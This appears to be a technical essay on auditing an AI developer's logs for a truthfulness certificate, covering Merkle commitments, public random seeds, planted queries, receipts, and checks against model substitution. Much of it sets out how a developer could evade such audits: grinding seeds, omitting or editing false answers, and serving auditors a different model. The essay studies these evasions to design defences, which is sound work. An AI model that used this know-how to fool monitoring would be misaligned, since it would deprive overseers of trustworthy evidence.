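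In the security analysis, the seed is the hash of all the roots, R = Hash(r1, r2, …, rn). Wang and colleagues show that nobody can predict the sampled positions when committing if the hash function behaves like a truly random one and nobody computes R until all the roots are public. The second assumption is strong, because the last participant to publish can see all the other roots, calculate R before publishing its own, and keep changing its root until it likes the result.

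With a single developer and a single root, the developer is always the last to publish. Each record has a random value attached to protect users' privacy, and changing one of these values changes the root, so the developer could get a new seed without altering any conversations. In a tree of a billion records, the update takes only about 30 hashes, and the developer could repeat it as many times as it wanted.

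Elsewhere, *VeriLLM* describes a safeguard in the protocol. The scheduler, which assigns work to the computers, feeds the roots into a verifiable random function. This resembles a hash function with a secret key. Only the key holder can compute the output, but anyone can verify it. Participants therefore can't test different roots in advance unless the scheduler helps them.

A truthfulness auditor could take the scheduler's place by registering a key before the period begins and computing the seed from the developer's root. The key and the root together allow only one output, so the auditor could not steer the result. But if the auditor secretly gave the developer the key, the developer could again search for a favorable seed, and nobody outside would know. A public beacon is therefore a better choice when the developer pays the auditor.

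Wang and colleagues also calculate how many entries to sample. If a share α of the entries is wrong, the chance of missing them all in n random draws is at most (1 − α)^n, so keeping that chance below δ requires

n ≥ (1/α) × ln(1/δ).

The same formula applies when some records in the log no longer match the commitment. If 0.1% of the records don't match and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing every mismatch, n is 2,996, so the 3,000 draws in the example certificate are just enough.

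### Dice and paper ballots

Some US states already fix records before a public random draw when they check election results. In a risk-limiting audit, officials compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the reported count. If the evidence for the reported winner is not strong enough, they examine more ballots and may eventually count them all by hand. The "risk limit" is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome.

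The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) requires most counties to upload two files with their hashes by 2 p.m. on the tenth day after an election. One is a manifest listing the batches of ballots and where the county stores them, and the other is the voting system's record of the votes on each ballot. On the thirteenth day, the state holds a public meeting to create the seed. Members of the public, chosen at random from those attending, take turns rolling a ten-sided die at least 20 times. Software uses SHA-256 to turn the seed into a list of ballots, which the state publishes that night.

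In 2025, Colorado's counties counted ballots until 14 November, and the state held its dice-rolling meeting on 17 November. The dice gave the seed 54023377576816319259. *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (Colorado Department of State, 2025) gives these dates and lists each roll. Anyone with the ballot manifests can use the seed to repeat the selection and check that the state examined the right ballots.

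Dice are slow, but spectators don't need to understand cryptography or trust the operator of a beacon. Other states use them too. WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) reports that randomly picked state employees in Georgia rolled 20 ten-sided dice in November 2026 to start audits in 20 counties. Texas also rolled dice for its first statewide risk-limiting audit.

Radcliffe (2026), in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, quotes the activist Joe Oltmann, who has promoted disputed claims about the 2020 election: "A dice roll is not an audit." He wanted a full hand count and the publication of every chain-of-custody record. A full count is unnecessary when a random sample gives strong evidence, especially with such a wide margin. But custody matters, because a random draw can only include ballots that are still in the boxes.

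### The 2004 recount in Cuyahoga County

The conduct of officials in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, after the 2004 presidential election shows what can happen without a public draw. In a recount, Ohio law required each county to select 3% of its ballots at random and count them by hand. If the result differed from the machine count, the county had to run a second random test, and if that also raised questions, it had to recount every ballot by hand (Salon, *Mixed verdicts in Ohio recount-rigging case*, 2007).

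Three days before the public recount, workers met behind closed doors and picked ballots that they knew would match the machine count. The prosecution argued that they wanted to avoid the work of a full hand count. The special prosecutor, Kevin Baxter, did not claim that the workers' actions changed the outcome of the election. The recount gave John Kerry 17 more votes and George W. Bush six fewer, according to the blog Election Updates, citing the Associated Press.

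In January 2007 a jury convicted two of them, Jacqueline Maiden and Kathleen Dreamer, of negligent misconduct, a felony, and of a lesser offence. It acquitted a third employee (Associated Press' *Election workers found guilty of rigging recount in 2004*). The judge sentenced the two women to 18 months in prison but suspended the sentences while they appealed.

Grollmus's *More Weird Adventures in the Board of Elections Recount Rigging Case* reports that the Ohio Supreme Court overturned the convictions in August 2007 because one of the prosecutors had once represented the judge. Grollmus also writes that the women were following orders, and that the county had used the illegal procedure for 20 years with an assistant prosecutor's approval. The court set a new trial for 5 November. Election Law @ Moritz's *State v. Maiden* (2007) lists a news headline from that day, "Probation given in recount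 rigging case".

Whoever was to blame, the same people had access to the ballots and chose the sample. If they had finalized the list of ballots and then rolled dice in public to choose the sample, looking through the ballots beforehand would not have helped them. A developer's staff could easily share their apparent motive, which was to avoid extra work. An engineer who expects a failed audit to mean weeks of more checks has a reason to prefer a clean sample, even if nobody at the company has asked for one.

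### Publishing a root every hour

A developer that commits to its log only just before an audit has had months to edit it in its own favor. Committing more often leaves less time for this, but the auditor then needs a way to confirm that the developer only adds entries and never changes or removes old ones. Certificate Transparency, a public system for checking the security of websites, shows how this can work.

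Browsers rely on certificates from outside companies to confirm that a site is genuine. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and created false certificates for Google and other sites. Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, in which public logs record certificates so that website owners can look for ones they never requested. Chrome and Safari now reject most new certificates without evidence of logging.

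These logs are append-only, meaning that operators can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without detection. They use Merkle trees for this. Suppose a log grows from eight entries to 12. The operator hashes the four new entries into a single value, h9–12, and computes the new root as

new root = H(old root ‖ h9–12).

Someone who saved the old root needs only h9–12 to check this equation. If it holds, the first eight entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. Logs of other sizes take a few more hashes, but the number grows as slowly with log size as it does for proofs about single records.

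An operator could still show different roots to different people, so the root has to be public, and independent observers compare the ones they have received. A developer should likewise publish its roots openly instead of emailing them to the auditor, and an outside party should record when each one appeared so that the developer can't backdate it. A user with a receipt, a signed proof that the developer logged her conversation, could check it against the public root.

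With hourly commitments, a 90-day quarter produces 2,160 roots, which take up about 69 kilobytes. The auditor can still sample from the whole quarter by numbering the records consecutively across hours. If the first hour has 400,000 records and the next has 350,000, position 500,000 is record 100,000 of the second hour. Developers may object to publishing hourly traffic figures, which competitors would like to see. They could instead publish a commitment to each figure and reveal the figure only to the auditor.

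Committing hourly helps mainly because much of the evidence about errors arrives after the records are fixed. Users complain the next day, a journalist tests a suspicious answer a week later, or the developer discovers in March that its search tool was faulty in January. Hourly commitment helps less if the developer automatically grades every answer as the model produces it, because the developer could then remove an answer within seconds, before even the shortest practical period ends.

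### Deletions and redactions

A Merkle tree lets a developer delete a user's conversation while keeping the log's hashes unchanged. The EU's data protection law lets people have their personal data erased in many circumstances, and normally gives a company a month to respond. If the user who asked about ibuprofen wants her conversation deleted, the developer erases the text and its random value but keeps h6. All the other proofs still work because they need only the hash. Without the random value, nobody can test guesses about the text against h6. A regulator might still consider the leftover hash personal data, so a certifier should get legal advice before relying on this method.

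The certifier also has to decide what happens when the auditor draws a deleted record. Counting every deleted record as a falsehood would be unfair. If users deleted 5% of records, the auditor would expect 150 deletions among 3,000 draws, and no model could pass. But if the auditor ignored deleted records, a developer could delete an embarrassing answer after the draw and blame the user.

The developer could enter each deletion in the log as a new record, so that the hourly root covers it. If the deletion came before the seed, the auditor would treat the deleted record as missing and report the share of such records. If it came after the seed, the auditor would count the answer as a falsehood unless the user's own request confirmed the deletion. The developer could still invent deletions before the draw, but it wouldn't know which records the auditor would examine, and a large number of invented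 deletions would noticeably raise the reported share.

The auditor could reduce the problem by drawing about 230 records each week from the week just finished, instead of drawing once at the end of the quarter. Many users would not yet have deleted their conversations, and for many who had, the developer would still be within the month it has to erase them. The developer would have to store the selected records securely until grading was finished, and some users may reasonably object even to that.

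If the developer redacts a name after committing to a record, the text no longer matches its hash. The developer could remove personal details before committing, but then the auditor could never check what it removed. A better method is to split each record into small pieces, such as single words, and give each piece its own random value and commitment. The developer can then open everything except the name and supply only the commitment for that piece. The auditor can see how much the developer has hidden and where, and the developer can't replace one word with another. If the auditor can't grade the answer without the hidden words, it should count the answer as a falsehood, like any other record the developer won't open.

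### False and missing entries

A commitment fixes what the developer entered in the log, but it can't establish that the entries are accurate or complete. If the developer's software changes "do not interact" to "interact" before computing the hash, the auditor will receive a valid proof for a sentence that the user never saw.

Colorado's election officials use separate evidence to check for both problems. They compare the electronic vote records with the paper ballots, and each county must confirm that the number of vote records equals the number of ballots in a manifest kept independently of the voting system. Auditors have no paper records to check a developer's log against.

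Suppose the developer leaves 2% of answers out of the log, choosing them as in the earlier example so that a true falsehood rate of 3% looks like 1.5%. The developer publishes each root on time, a beacon supplies the seed, all 3,000 proofs succeed, and the model passes.

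## Detecting conversations missing from the log

To catch a developer that left 2% of its answers out of the log, the auditor needs evidence from outside the log, such as a question the auditor asked, a proof kept by a user, or a count made by another company.

### What completeness means

The missing share, w, is the fraction of answers in the population that have no record in the sampling frame. A log is complete if w is zero. Invented records do not change w, but they can still distort the sample.

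The certifier has to define the population of conversations without referring to the log. If a certificate covers "all logged conversations", the log is complete by definition, even if the developer logged only half of the conversations it served.

The certifier also has to specify when the log must be complete, because records expire. If the developer publishes the root of the log's hash tree every hour, each publication is the natural deadline. The tree keeps the hash of any record the developer deletes after that, but it has no trace of a conversation that was never logged.

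### What developers keep

Developers publish how long they keep conversations. The terms for consumer chats are in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. OpenAI and Anthropic have separate terms for their APIs, and Anthropic's are in *How long do you store my organization's data?* The usual periods in late 2026 were as follows.

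| Traffic | How long the developer keeps the text |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Claude, saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT, temporary chats | Up to 30 days |
| Gemini, saved chats | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting |
| Gemini, temporary chats | 72 hours |
| OpenAI and Anthropic APIs | Usually about 30 days |
| API use under a zero-retention agreement | Not kept |

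An auditor who drew a single sample a week after a quarter ended would find API records from only about its last 23 days. The weekly draws suggested earlier would fix this for the APIs and ChatGPT's temporary chats, but the auditor would have to sample Gemini's temporary chats at least every three days.

Providers keep some conversations much longer than others, for reasons related to their content. Anthropic keeps chats for up to two years if its automated systems flag them as violating its usage policy, and keeps data connected with user feedback for five years. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. Suppose a service gave a million answers in January, 2% of them false, and deleted them all after 30 days except 5,000 that users had commented on. If 20% of those were false, an auditor who sampled January's answers in June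 would get a falsehood rate ten times too high.

Under zero retention, the developer never stores the text. OpenAI told business customers that, for this reason, the court's order to preserve its logs did not affect such data. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) confirmed that eligible customers could keep using its newest models with zero retention.

Anthropic took the opposite approach with Claude Fable 5 in June. Its *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for its most capable models, with a temporary exemption for some customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a replacement in which customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, so the log would exist but Anthropic would not hold it.

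Many businesses also buy access to the models from cloud companies, which may not pass the text of conversations on to the developer. Microsoft says prompts and answers for the OpenAI models it hosts are not available to OpenAI. AWS's *Data retention* says Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, keeps no text for Claude Opus 4.8. For the newer Claude Fable models, Bedrock keeps the text for up to 30 days but does not share it with Anthropic. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that for most OpenAI models Bedrock keeps only the traffic its classifiers flag, which is not a random sample.

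Even an honest developer can't produce a complete log of everything its model tells people. A certifier could limit the certificate to traffic the developer can log, such as consumer chats. It could also sample the logs that business customers keep, but would need each customer's permission.

### Planted queries

Suppose the auditor uses an ordinary account at 14:20 on 12 January to ask whether grapefruit juice is safe with simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. The auditor saves the question, the answer and the time. Once the developer has published the root for that hour, the auditor can ask for the conversation's record and its Merkle proof. If the developer can't supply them, at least one conversation is missing from the log.

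The auditor should wait until the quarter is over before asking the developer about the accounts it opened, because asking earlier would show the developer which accounts to log with special care. Temporary chats expire before the quarter ends, so the auditor would have to ask about them before they expire and then open new accounts.

Let m now stand for the number of planted queries. If each is as likely to be missing as a real conversation, all of them will be in the log with probability (1 − w)^m. The auditor will therefore discover a gap with probability

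1 − (1 − w)^m.

If 2% of conversations are missing, 150 planted queries will reveal this about 95% of the time.

If the developer finds all m queries, the auditor can also calculate the largest share of conversations, w, that might be missing. At 95% confidence, w solves (1 − w)^m = 0.05, which gives about ln(20)/m, or 3/m.

The auditor can add this figure to the bound from the graded sample. As before, let p be the falsehood rate in the population, s the rate among answers in the log, and q the rate among missing answers. Since q can't exceed 100%,

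p = (1 − w)s + wq ≤ s + w.

For the example certificate, with a sample bound of 1.92% and a limit of 2%, the totals are:

| Planted queries, all found | Highest missing share | Bound on the falsehood rate |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1.97% |

The model fails with 300 planted queries and passes with 6,000, which is about 67 a day over a quarter. The minimum needed to pass is about 3,750. Even with 6,000, one query missing from the log would raise the total to almost exactly 2%, and two would make the model fail.

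Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 10%. The certifier can therefore claim only 90% confidence in the sum of the bounds.

To claim 95% confidence, the certifier has to split a 5% risk between the two bounds. With an even split, this model would fail however many queries the auditor planted, because the sample bound alone is slightly over 2% at a risk of 2.5%. If the certifier instead allowed a risk of 4.5% for the sample and 0.5% for the planted queries, 9,000 planted queries would be enough.

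The total counts every missing answer as false. This is too pessimistic if a server failed at random, but a developer that hides answers will choose false ones.

### How planted queries can differ from real ones

The calculation fails if the developer can recognise planted queries. Godinot and colleagues deal with a similar problem in audits that use planted queries, or canaries, to detect altered answers. Their formula includes the probability that the company can't tell a canary from other queries. If r is that probability, the chance of detecting missing records becomes

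1 − (1 − rw)^m,

and the bound on w becomes about 3/(rm). Suppose the developer recognises half of the 6,000 planted queries and makes sure to log them. The missing share could then be as high as 0.1%, and the model fails with a total of 2.02%. To pass, r has to be at least about 62%.

The auditor can test whether its planted queries are recognizable from their wording. It can mix planted conversations with some of the 3,000 real ones it already has from the graded sample, then train a classifier to separate the two. If the classifier does no better than chance, a developer looking only at the text probably couldn't reliably tell them apart either. But the developer can also see the age of the account, the payment card and the network address. A new account that asks one question about grapefruit and never returns may be easy to spot.

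Real conversations from one quarter's sample would also help the auditor write more natural queries for the next. However, they would not help the auditor identify types of traffic that the log already lacks. For example, if the developer never logs conversations with uploaded medical records, none will appear in the sample, and the auditor may not think to plant any.

The auditor's planted queries should include questions that the model often gets wrong. A developer that removes false answers has no reason to remove correct ones, so 6,000 easy questions like "What is the capital of France?" would probably all remain in its log.

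In the earlier example, the developer withheld 20,000 of a million answers, including 15,300 of the 30,000 false ones. A false answer therefore had a 51% chance of being missing from the log, and a true one about 0.5%. If 30% of the answers to planted queries were false, about 16% of the planted queries would be missing, and the auditor would need to plant 18 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

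An auditor who plants only hard questions can't estimate what share of ordinary traffic is missing. It can estimate u, the share of false answers that are missing, which is more useful. The false answers still in the log make up p(1 − u) of the population. They also equal (1 − w)s, which is no more than s, so

p ≤ s/(1 − u).

Suppose the auditor receives 100 false answers to its planted queries and later finds all 100 in the log. Then u is at most about 3%, so the bound on the falsehood rate is 1.92%/0.97, or 1.98%, and the model passes. If the model gets a third of the hard questions wrong, collecting 100 false answers takes about 300 queries instead of several thousand.

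To get this saving, someone has to grade the answers to the planted queries. The method also assumes that the developer is as likely to remove a false answer to a planted query as any other false answer. A developer that finds its errors through user complaints would leave false answers to planted queries in the log, unless the auditor complained about them as often as real users complain about theirs.

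Conversations can also go missing in groups, for instance when a data centre fails for an hour or a setting excludes certain accounts. Suppose the auditor sends its 6,000 queries from 20 accounts, and the developer's software logs either all of an account's conversations or none. The auditor then has only 20 independent checks, and as many as 14% of accounts could be missing. Using thousands of accounts would solve this, but opening and maintaining them would be expensive, and a developer that looks for fake accounts might close many of them.

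### Receipts from volunteers

A more basic objection to planted queries is that auditors do not know what users ask. People paste in their payslips, return to the same chat for weeks and switch languages halfway through a sentence. An auditor could imitate some of this but couldn't know how much it had missed.

Receipts avoid the problem because they come from real conversations. When the model answers, the developer's server also sends the user's app a signed statement containing the record's commitment and the hour whose root will cover it. Certificate Transparency logs issue a similar signed promise when they accept a certificate. After the developer publishes the root, the app requests the Merkle proof. If the developer can't provide the proof, it has broken its promise, and the signed statement is much better evidence of this than a screenshot.

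Volunteers would not have to show anyone their conversations, because the app could compare the hashes itself and report only how many receipts it checked and how many failed.

The developer would have to send receipts to every user by default. If only volunteers got them, the developer would know whose conversations to log. A dishonest developer could also leave a conversation out of the log and send no receipt for it, so the app should count answers that arrive without a receipt.

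People who volunteer for an audit are probably more interested in technology than most users, and they may turn the app off before asking about an abortion or a criminal charge. Suppose 3% of all answers are in temporary chats, and none of the volunteers uses them. The developer could leave all of those chats out of the log and every receipt would still match. In the worst case, the falsehood rate could be 1.92% plus 3%, or nearly 5%, however many receipts the volunteers checked.

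The number of volunteers matters as well as the number of receipts. If 500 people each check 40 conversations, the auditor has 20,000 receipts. But if the developer's software leaves out whole accounts, the relevant number is 500, and up to 0.6% of accounts could be missing. That is too many for the example certificate, even if the volunteers are perfectly typical.

To reduce the bias, the auditor could recruit volunteers from a panel chosen at random from postal addresses, as Ipsos did for its vaccination survey. Some people would still refuse, especially those with the most private conversations. Planted queries can cover part of what the volunteers leave out, since an auditor can open temporary chats and repeatedly ask about subjects such as abortion. A certifier should require both methods and compare the volunteers' use of the product with total figures for each type of chat.

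### Independent counts

The auditor can also reconcile the log with separate counts of the traffic. API customers usually pay by the token, a short piece of text, so their bills show how much text the model processed.

According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google stores no prompts or answers for OpenAI models under zero data retention, but it still records token counts and other billing data. An auditor could use these records to measure traffic missing from every log. Google's figures would also be more independent than OpenAI's own, though Google earns money from the same sales.

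Suppose customers paid for 10 billion tokens, but the questions and answers in the log add up to only 9.75 billion. The missing tokens are 2.5% of the total, but the share of missing exchanges could be very different. The log could be missing 50,000 exchanges of 5,000 tokens each, or 5 million exchanges of 50 tokens each. The auditor would need a separate count of requests to know how many exchanges are missing.

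An outside company may be able to count requests that nobody pays for. OpenAI uses Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, to receive and decrypt requests to its US and European API addresses. Cloudflare could presumably count these requests without keeping the text, and a developer could arrange the same for its free consumer product. Companies that see only encrypted traffic could measure its volume, but images and files would make volume a rough guide to the number of answers.

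Reconciliation is good at finding large gaps, including ones in traffic the auditor never thought to test. It is unlikely to find a gap of 0.08%, the most the example certificate allows. Failed requests, automatic retries and different rules for counting a model's hidden reasoning could easily cause larger discrepancies. A developer could also remove false answers and add the same amount of invented text, leaving the totals unchanged.

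### Facebook's missing users

In September 2021 Facebook admitted that it had left about half of its US users out of data it gave to academics working with Social Science One, a consortium founded in 2018 to study social media's effect on elections and democracy. The researchers had used the data for two years, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021).

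Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*, quoting the Washington Post, reports that the missing half consisted of US users with no detectable political leanings, whom Facebook had excluded. The remaining users had engaged with political pages enough for Facebook to classify them, which seriously distorted the data for studying political misinformation.

Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, found the error by comparing the data with separate figures that Facebook had published in August about its top posts (ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*). Both sets of figures therefore came from the same company. Facebook apologised to the researchers and blamed a "technical error". It said the data for other countries was accurate but the correction could take weeks because there was so much data to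 process (Engadget). The error affected an unknown number of academic papers.

Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of the missing data in *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, which repeated an analysis they had published only weeks before the admission. Fake news made up 10% of US users' clicks on web addresses in December 2018 in the original data, and 7% in the corrected data. If the excluded users had made half of all the clicks, fake news would have been about 4% of theirs.

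The error therefore made Facebook look worse than it should have, which suggests an accident. The main finding of Allen and colleagues still stood, because it concerned a different omission. Facebook openly limited the data to web addresses that users had shared publicly at least 100 times, and fake news was more likely than other content to pass that threshold. In a representative panel from the research company Nielsen, which did not have this limit, fake news made up only 2.5% of clicks. The documented limit distorted the figure more than the error that dropped half the users.

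Receipts could not have exposed the error, because the data contained only totals for each web address, with no individual records. If there had been individual records and five randomly chosen US users had looked for their own clicks, there is about a 97% chance that at least one would have failed to find theirs, but five volunteers who followed politics closely might well have all found theirs.

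The original paper also contained a clue that users were missing from Facebook's data. Allen and colleagues had applied Facebook's 100-share threshold to the Nielsen panel in two ways, and both gave 7%, compared with 10% in Facebook's data. Readers could have attributed the difference to a harmless cause, such as people using phones instead of computers, but it disappeared once Facebook restored the missing users. A certifier that compares a log with outside figures should decide beforehand how large a discrepancy the developer must explain.

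## Checking that the logged answers are the ones users received

A developer can log every conversation and still mislead the auditor by changing the model's answers in the log. If its software makes the changes before computing the hash, as in the ibuprofen example, every Merkle proof still succeeds. If the real falsehood rate is 3% and the developer corrects half of the false answers in the log, the logged rate will be 1.5%. That takes 15,000 edits per million answers and barely changes any count of conversations or tokens.

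The most direct check is to compare the log with a copy of the answers that the developer doesn't hold. An auditor who planted queries can save the answers and compare them with the logged ones, word for word. If the developer edits half of its false answers, an auditor who received five false answers to planted queries has a 97% chance of finding at least one that was edited. Receipts allow the same check on real conversations, provided the developer sends the record's random value with each receipt so that the user's app can hash the text on the screen.

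Matching copies confirm the wording of an answer, but they don't establish which model wrote it or how that model would answer today.

### Recorded and replayed answers

An auditor who has drawn 3,000 records can either grade the recorded answers or put the questions to the model again and grade the new answers.

Recorded answers are evidence of what happened during the quarter, including on days when the search tool was faulty and during hours when the developer coped with demand by switching to a configuration that used less compute. Their weakness is that the developer controlled them before the auditor did.

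Replays are a good test for edited answers because the auditor sees each answer as the model produces it, before anyone can edit it. Suppose the 3,000 records originally included 90 false answers and the developer corrected 45 of them. If the questions are intact and the model hasn't changed, the replays should still produce about 90 false answers. The chance of a gap that large between two unedited sets of answers is well under one in a thousand.

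Replays are less reliable at revealing deletions. If the model always gets the same questions wrong, deleting the record of a false answer also removes the question the model gets wrong, so replays of the remaining questions will match their records. If errors are mostly random and every question has a 3% chance of a false answer, deleting half of the false answers lowers the rate in the records to about 1.5%, but replays will still show about 3%, which reveals the deletion. Real models probably fall between these two cases.

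A developer could also edit the logged question, and only an outside copy would expose the change. For example, if the developer changes "ibuprofen" to "paracetamol", the recorded answer that the drug doesn't interact with lisinopril becomes true, and replaying the altered question will probably produce a true answer too.

A replayed answer can differ from the record even if nobody altered the record. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a true answer once and a false one the next time. A question asked in January about last night's football match refers to a different match when replayed in April. The original answer may also have relied on a web page that has since changed, or on a file the user uploaded and the developer later deleted. The auditor should set such questions aside using a rule it fixed before seeing the new answers, and report how many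 it set aside.

The auditor also has to know that the model answering in April is the one that answered users in January.

### Serving one model and testing another

In model substitution, a company runs a different model from the one it names, usually to save money, since a smaller model needs less computing power. Quantization also saves money by storing the model's numbers with fewer digits, but it may make the answers slightly worse. A developer seeking a truthfulness certificate could serve the cheaper version to users and the more expensive one to the auditor.

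Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, shows how a provider can defeat an earlier check called SVIP. In SVIP, a verifier receives an answer and then asks for a sample of the model's internal calculations. By then the provider knows who is asking, so it can run the advertised model for the verifier and a substitute for everyone else.

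Liu's remedy requires the provider to publish a Merkle root with every answer, which commits it to features of the model's internal state at each position in the text. The verifier then opens a few random positions and compares them with reference values from the advertised model. The check rejected all 17 substitutes Liu tried, including some trained to imitate the advertised model, while a version of SVIP failed to catch any of them. Committing added at most 2.1% to computing time when the provider handled 32 requests together. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards, and Liu does not claim that the method would detect a fully retrained substitute.

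A provider could still run the advertised model in the background, just to produce the commitments, while users read the substitute's answers. In Liu's tests this took 97% as long as honest service, so a provider would save almost no money by doing it. A developer with another motive might do it anyway, for example if users preferred the substitute because it agreed with them more often.

### IMMACULATE

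Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, describe a way to check a much larger model without seeing it. Their auditor behaves like any other customer until it has an answer, and only then asks the provider to prove where the answer came from. The audit has four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model it claims to run, in a full-precision version.
2. For every request, the server records the logits, which are the scores the model uses to pick each token. It sends the user a commitment to these scores along with the answer.
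3. The auditor sends ordinary-looking questions. As soon as it receives an answer, it identifies itself and demands a proof.
4. The server runs the committed model over the same answer and proves how far the recorded scores are from that model's scores. The proof does not reveal the model.

Guo and colleagues make the committed model follow the tokens in the original answer and compare only the scores at each step. Running the model again and comparing the two texts would be simpler, but an honest provider could fail that test. Graphics processors round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, which can change one token, and everything after it may then change too.

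One of their measures of the difference is total variation distance. Suppose the next word can only be "not" or "sometimes", and the committed model gives these words probabilities of 60% and 40%. If the recorded scores give 59% and 41%, the distance is 0.01. If they give 35% and 65%, it is 0.25, which rounding is unlikely to explain.

For Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of tokens in honest runs, 1.7% when the server used a lower-precision version, and 11% when it substituted the 8-billion-parameter Llama. In a 300-token answer, that is usually no tokens above 0.1 for an honest run, about five for the lower-precision version, and about 33 for the smaller model.

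The auditor flags an answer if too many of its tokens have large distances. Guo and colleagues set the threshold high enough that they estimate no more than one false alarm in 100,000 honest answers. At that threshold they tested maths problems and two sets of factual questions:

| What the server did | Share of its answers flagged |
|---|---|
| Replaced Llama 3 70B with the 8B version | 42% to 99% |
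| Replaced Qwen3 32B with the 14B version | 96% to 97% |
| Ran one of four models at lower precision | 1.3% to 10.3% |

A low detection rate is enough if the auditor audits often. If the server cheats on 10% of requests and the auditor detects 1% of those cases, the auditor will catch it in about one audit in 1,000. As with planted queries, about 3,000 audits then give a 95% chance of at least one detection.

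Guo and colleagues suggest running 3,000 audits a day and tolerating up to three flags. They assume a detection rate of only 1% for each dishonest answer, which gives at least a 30% chance of catching a dishonest server each day. Over a month, it would almost certainly be caught. An honest server would fail on less than one day in 10 million.

That last figure depends on the estimated false-alarm rate, which Guo and colleagues could not measure directly. They observed no false alarms in thousands of honest requests, but 3,000 requests without one rule out only rates above about 0.1%. They estimated the rate at one in 100,000 by fitting a statistical model to the most extreme honest results. If the real rate were 0.1%, an honest server would fail about one day in three. A certifier would need a much larger trial on the developer's own hardware before revoking a certificate on this evidence.

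Recording and committing the scores reduced the server's output by 0.3% to 1%. In the prototype, which produced the proofs in a secure enclave on an ordinary processor, each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, so proving a ten-second answer would take more than an hour. This is practical for a few thousand answers a day but not for all of them.

The scores also take up about a kilobyte per token for the largest open models. A service that gave a billion 500-token answers a day would add 500 terabytes of scores daily. Guo and colleagues let the provider delete the scores after a set time if nobody asks for an audit. A certifier that wanted proofs for its 3,000 sampled records would therefore do better to draw some every week than to wait until the end of the quarter.

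IMMACULATE assumes that the provider wants to save or earn money, that it cheats on at least 10% of requests, and that it can't tell the auditor from other users. A developer seeking a truthfulness certificate could gain from cheating on far fewer requests. If it used a different model for 1.5% of them, the auditor would need about 475 audits for a 95% chance of catching it, at the table's lowest detection rate for substitution (42%). If it instead ran the model at lower precision for the same share of requests, the detection rate would be 1.3% and the auditor would need about 15,000 audits. Over that many audits, an honest developer would have about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm.

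Each demand for proof also exposes an account, so an auditor would use up accounts quickly. Volunteers could help, because every user receives a commitment to the scores and could demand proof about a real conversation.

The proof covers the model's calculation, but a chatbot's answer also depends on hidden instructions and search results that the developer adds to the question. The auditor would have to see these or have a cryptographic commitment to them. Otherwise, the developer could give selected accounts better instructions and still prove that the right model answered. IMMACULATE doesn't examine the log either, so the auditor has to check later that the same answer appears there.

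*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a lighter scheme that adds 0.97% to the provider's computing time for Llama 2 and requires even less from the verifier. However, a trusted party must set it up, and the verifier receives the model itself, which most commercial developers would refuse.

### Hiding the test questions among others

If the developer knows which questions the auditor is replaying, it can correct the answers one by one without using another model. Godinot and colleagues calculate how few changes this takes in a fairness audit, which compares how often a system makes a favourable decision for two groups. With 400 test cases split evenly between the groups, the system's provider can hide a one-percentage-point gap by changing two decisions.

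The R²esPIR protocol makes the provider answer many more cases than the auditor will use. The two sides first agree on a large candidate set. The provider answers every case in it and sends the auditor a digest that commits it to those answers, so it can't change them later. The auditor then picks a random subset and retrieves only those answers, without revealing which ones.

The last step uses private information retrieval. Suppose the provider's answers to four cases are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and sends it to the provider. The provider multiplies each answer by the matching number in the list and adds up the results. The encryption lets the provider do this arithmetic without decrypting the list, so the provider never learns where the 1 is. The auditor decrypts the total, which is the third answer.

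A provider can still change answers throughout the candidate set. To catch this, the auditor includes k canaries whose real answers it already knows, perhaps from using the public product. If the provider changes c of the N candidate answers, the formula for planted queries gives a chance of detection of

1 − (1 − r × c/N)^k,

where r is again the probability that the provider doesn't recognise a canary.

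Godinot and colleagues calculated this for systems they trained on three datasets, assuming that the provider wanted to hide half of its unfairness. The table gives some of their results with 50 canaries. In an ordinary audit, the provider sees the test cases.

| Data and groups compared | Changes needed, ordinary audit | Changes needed, hidden audit | Detection, ordinary | Detection, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
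| Criminal defendants, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card customers, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The candidate sets were twice as large as the audit sets, so four times as many changes means the provider altered twice the share of answers. Detection was poor for hate speech because the smaller language group made up only 8% of the cases, and the provider could close the gap with very few changes.

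Hiding the test cases makes the provider choose between a greater risk of detection and a greater risk of failing, so these improvements depend on how cautious the provider is. The figures for the hidden audit are for a provider that removes the whole gap because it doesn't know which cases the auditor will draw and wants a high chance of passing. A provider willing to accept an even chance could remove only half the gap. For the criminal defendants, that would take about 78 changes among 2,778 candidates, the same share as 39 among 1,389, and the canaries would catch it no more often than in the ordinary audit.

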